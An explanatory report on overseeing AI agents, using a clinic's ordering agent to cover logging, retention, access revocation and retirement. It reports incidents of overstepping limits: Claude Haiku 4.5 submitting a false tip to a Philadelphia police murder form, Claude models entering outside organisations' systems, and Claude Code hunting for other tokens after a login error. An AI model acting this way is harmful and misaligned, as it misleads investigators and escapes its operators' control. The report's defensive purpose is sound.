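An incident from July 2026 shows how long a harmful action can go unnoticed in the records. Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. On 18 July the model filled in the page's form, claiming to remember someone near the scene who matched the description.

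Hutchinson (2026), in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, reports that the instructions prohibited the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. The form was open to the public, so no access control blocked the model either.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, after 72 days, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" and described it as two months, though it was closer to three.

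According to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), the police found Claude's false tip in the website's records after Anthropic told them about it. The tip had been marked as spam and never reached investigators. Even with this record, the police had little chance of tracing the tip to an AI company by themselves, because it read like a message from a human witness.

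Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as "minimal". That describes the outcome fairly, but in Philadelphia the outcome depended on the tip landing in the spam folder. The company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

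Detection was also slow in the more serious cases, in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. An AI agent ran the search and missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator, and found an incident from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. This simple filter flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%, for Claude to review. The review found the four incidents already known and nothing else as severe.

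The clinic's task is easier because its agent has a short list of permitted actions. A program can check each log entry as it arrives and alert a named employee if the agent sends anything to an address not on the list. Once a week, staff can compare suppliers' invoices with the log to find unrecorded orders. Reports from outsiders also help, so the agent's messages should include a notice that an AI system sent them and a contact at the clinic.

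### What to leave out and how long to keep the rest

A log containing every email and appointment the agent read would be a second copy of the clinic's sensitive data, and probably a less protected one. The log entry above avoids this by recording only an email's number and a count of procedures. Investigators will sometimes need the full text, though, because a hidden instruction is visible only there.

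The clinic can encrypt the full text of each task with a separate key and store the encrypted text outside the log, keeping only its hash in the log entry. The software erases the text by destroying the key. This leaves the hash chain intact, whereas deleting part of an entry would break it.

| Record | Who may read it | How long the clinic keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Log entries, with numbers instead of patients' names | Security staff | 12 months |
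| Encrypted emails, requests and model outputs | Two named employees together, after an alert | 90 days |
| Orders and invoices | Accounts staff | As long as tax law requires |
| Everything about an open incident | Its investigators | Until the case is closed |

The periods in the first two rows are a judgement, informed by the Anthropic cases. Anthropic took 72 days to find the Philadelphia tip and about seven months to find the January incident. With the same delays, a clinic that erased its texts after 30 days could not have reconstructed the first case, and one that kept its log for six months would have lost its record of the second.

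EU data protection law, however, lets the clinic keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires. The log also records the nurses' work, so the clinic should tell them what it contains. It should also log each search, so that a manager can't secretly use the log to count how often a nurse asks for supplies.

The EU's AI Act sets a minimum period for keeping logs, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The provider and the organisation that uses the system must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise.

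These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices. An agent that orders dressings probably belongs to neither group. If the clinic also let it decide which emergency patients to treat first, the duties would apply from December 2027.

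### How long withdrawn access keeps working

Suppose an alert shows that the agent is copying the appointment list. An administrator first has to cancel the agent's registration and its refresh tokens at the login service, or the agent will obtain a new access token. The services must then stop accepting the access token it already has.

If the clinic relies on expiry alone, the delay depends on the token's lifetime *L* and on how long a service reuses an earlier decision, *C*. Take a token that lasts 10 minutes and a database that remembers each "allow" for 5 minutes. The database may check the token just before it expires and go on accepting requests for another 5 minutes. If the administrator acts right after the login service has issued the token, the agent keeps its access for up to

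*L* + *C* = 10 + 5 = 15 minutes

At two actions a second, the agent could take 15 × 60 × 2 = 1,800 actions in 15 minutes. The daily spending limit still caps what it can buy, but 1,800 reads would be enough to copy several weeks of appointments.

| How the database learns of the withdrawal | Longest delay | Actions at two a second |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry, with decisions remembered for 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 1,800 |
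| Expiry, with decisions forgotten when the token expires | 10 minutes | 1,200 |
| A revocation list that it fetches every minute | 1 minute | 120 |
| A security signal that arrives within 2 seconds | 2 seconds | 4 |
| A question to the login service before every action | Almost none | Only those already under way |

A revocation list contains the serial numbers of cancelled tokens. The figures for the list and the signal apply only if the database also clears its cached decisions when it receives a cancellation. Checking with the login service on every request withdraws access fastest, but it slows each request and stops all work when the login service is down.

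The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework is a standard for notifying many services of a security event at once. The database, the ordering service and an outside stock application subscribe to events from the clinic's login service. When the administrator blocks the agent, the login service sends each subscriber a signed message that names the agent and the event. The subscriber verifies the signature and ends the agent's sessions. A service that doesn't subscribe, or misses the message, leaves those sessions open, so the agent's access still needs a short expiry time as a fallback.

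The OpenID Foundation wants organisations to be able to withdraw one agent's access without affecting its user's account or other agents, which is possible only if the agent has its own identity.

A cap on how fast the agent can read records reduces the damage during any delay in withdrawing its access. If the agent needs 40 appointment records a day, the database can limit it to 100 reads an hour, so a 15-minute delay exposes at most 100 records. Staff should also rehearse the withdrawal by blocking the agent on a quiet morning and measuring how long any service keeps accepting its requests.

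### Retiring the agent

Eventually the clinic replaces its agent. Switching off the program leaves its keys, permissions and data behind, so staff have to remove those separately:

1. **Find every copy and sub-agent.** The registry of authorized agents is a starting point, but the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may start sub-agents that their operators can't always see. Staff should also search the login service for tokens that name the agent as a current or previous actor, and check scheduled jobs and employees' laptops.
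2. **Finish or hand over open work.** Somebody has to take over unpaid orders and deliveries still on their way.
3. **Revoke keys and grants.** These include the agent's SPIRE registration, refresh tokens, API keys at suppliers, payment tokens and the public key on the clinic's website. Booth and colleagues mention SCIM, a standard for managing accounts across systems, as a possible way to revoke an agent's identity in all of them. Suppliers that don't support it need an email or a phone call.
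4. **Delete the memory or hand it over.** The new agent may need prices and delivery times. It should receive only those fixed fields, not free-text notes. Staff also have to deal with backups and any copies at the company that provided the model.
5. **Erase the robot.** If the robot goes too, staff delete its maps, saved video, Wi-Fi password and clinic certificate, and destroy the key that encrypted its storage. They also remove the clinic as owner in the manufacturer's cloud service. Otherwise the clinic might still be able to watch the next owner's corridors.
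6. **Keep the records that the law requires.** Besides the logs and invoices, the clinic needs the agent's old public keys and certificates, because nobody can verify its past signatures without them.
7. **Try the old credentials.** Every service should refuse them, and any later attempt to use one should raise an alert. The clinic should never give the old identifier to a new agent, or their records would run together.

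### Agents without an owner

Organisations often skip these steps. The OpenID Foundation warns that an agent may still have active refresh tokens after it finishes its task. Members of its working group have seen live systems that store four-month tokens for agents, and have heard from organisations that have difficulty revoking permissions. These observations come from people who work on identity systems, not from a survey, so they don't show how common the problem is.

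A forgotten credential is more dangerous when other agents run on the same computers. After a login error, an agent might search for other tokens, as Claude Code did, and find the forgotten one.

Such agents often lose their owner when an employee changes jobs. The clinic can give each agent a named owner, a deputy and an end date, and have the login service suspend the agent unless the owner or deputy renews it every 90 days. When an owner leaves, the personnel office should notify the deputy the same day. The renewal rule will occasionally stop a useful agent because both people forgot, but a nurse will then notice that the dressings haven't come, whereas an abandoned agent that still works may go unnoticed.
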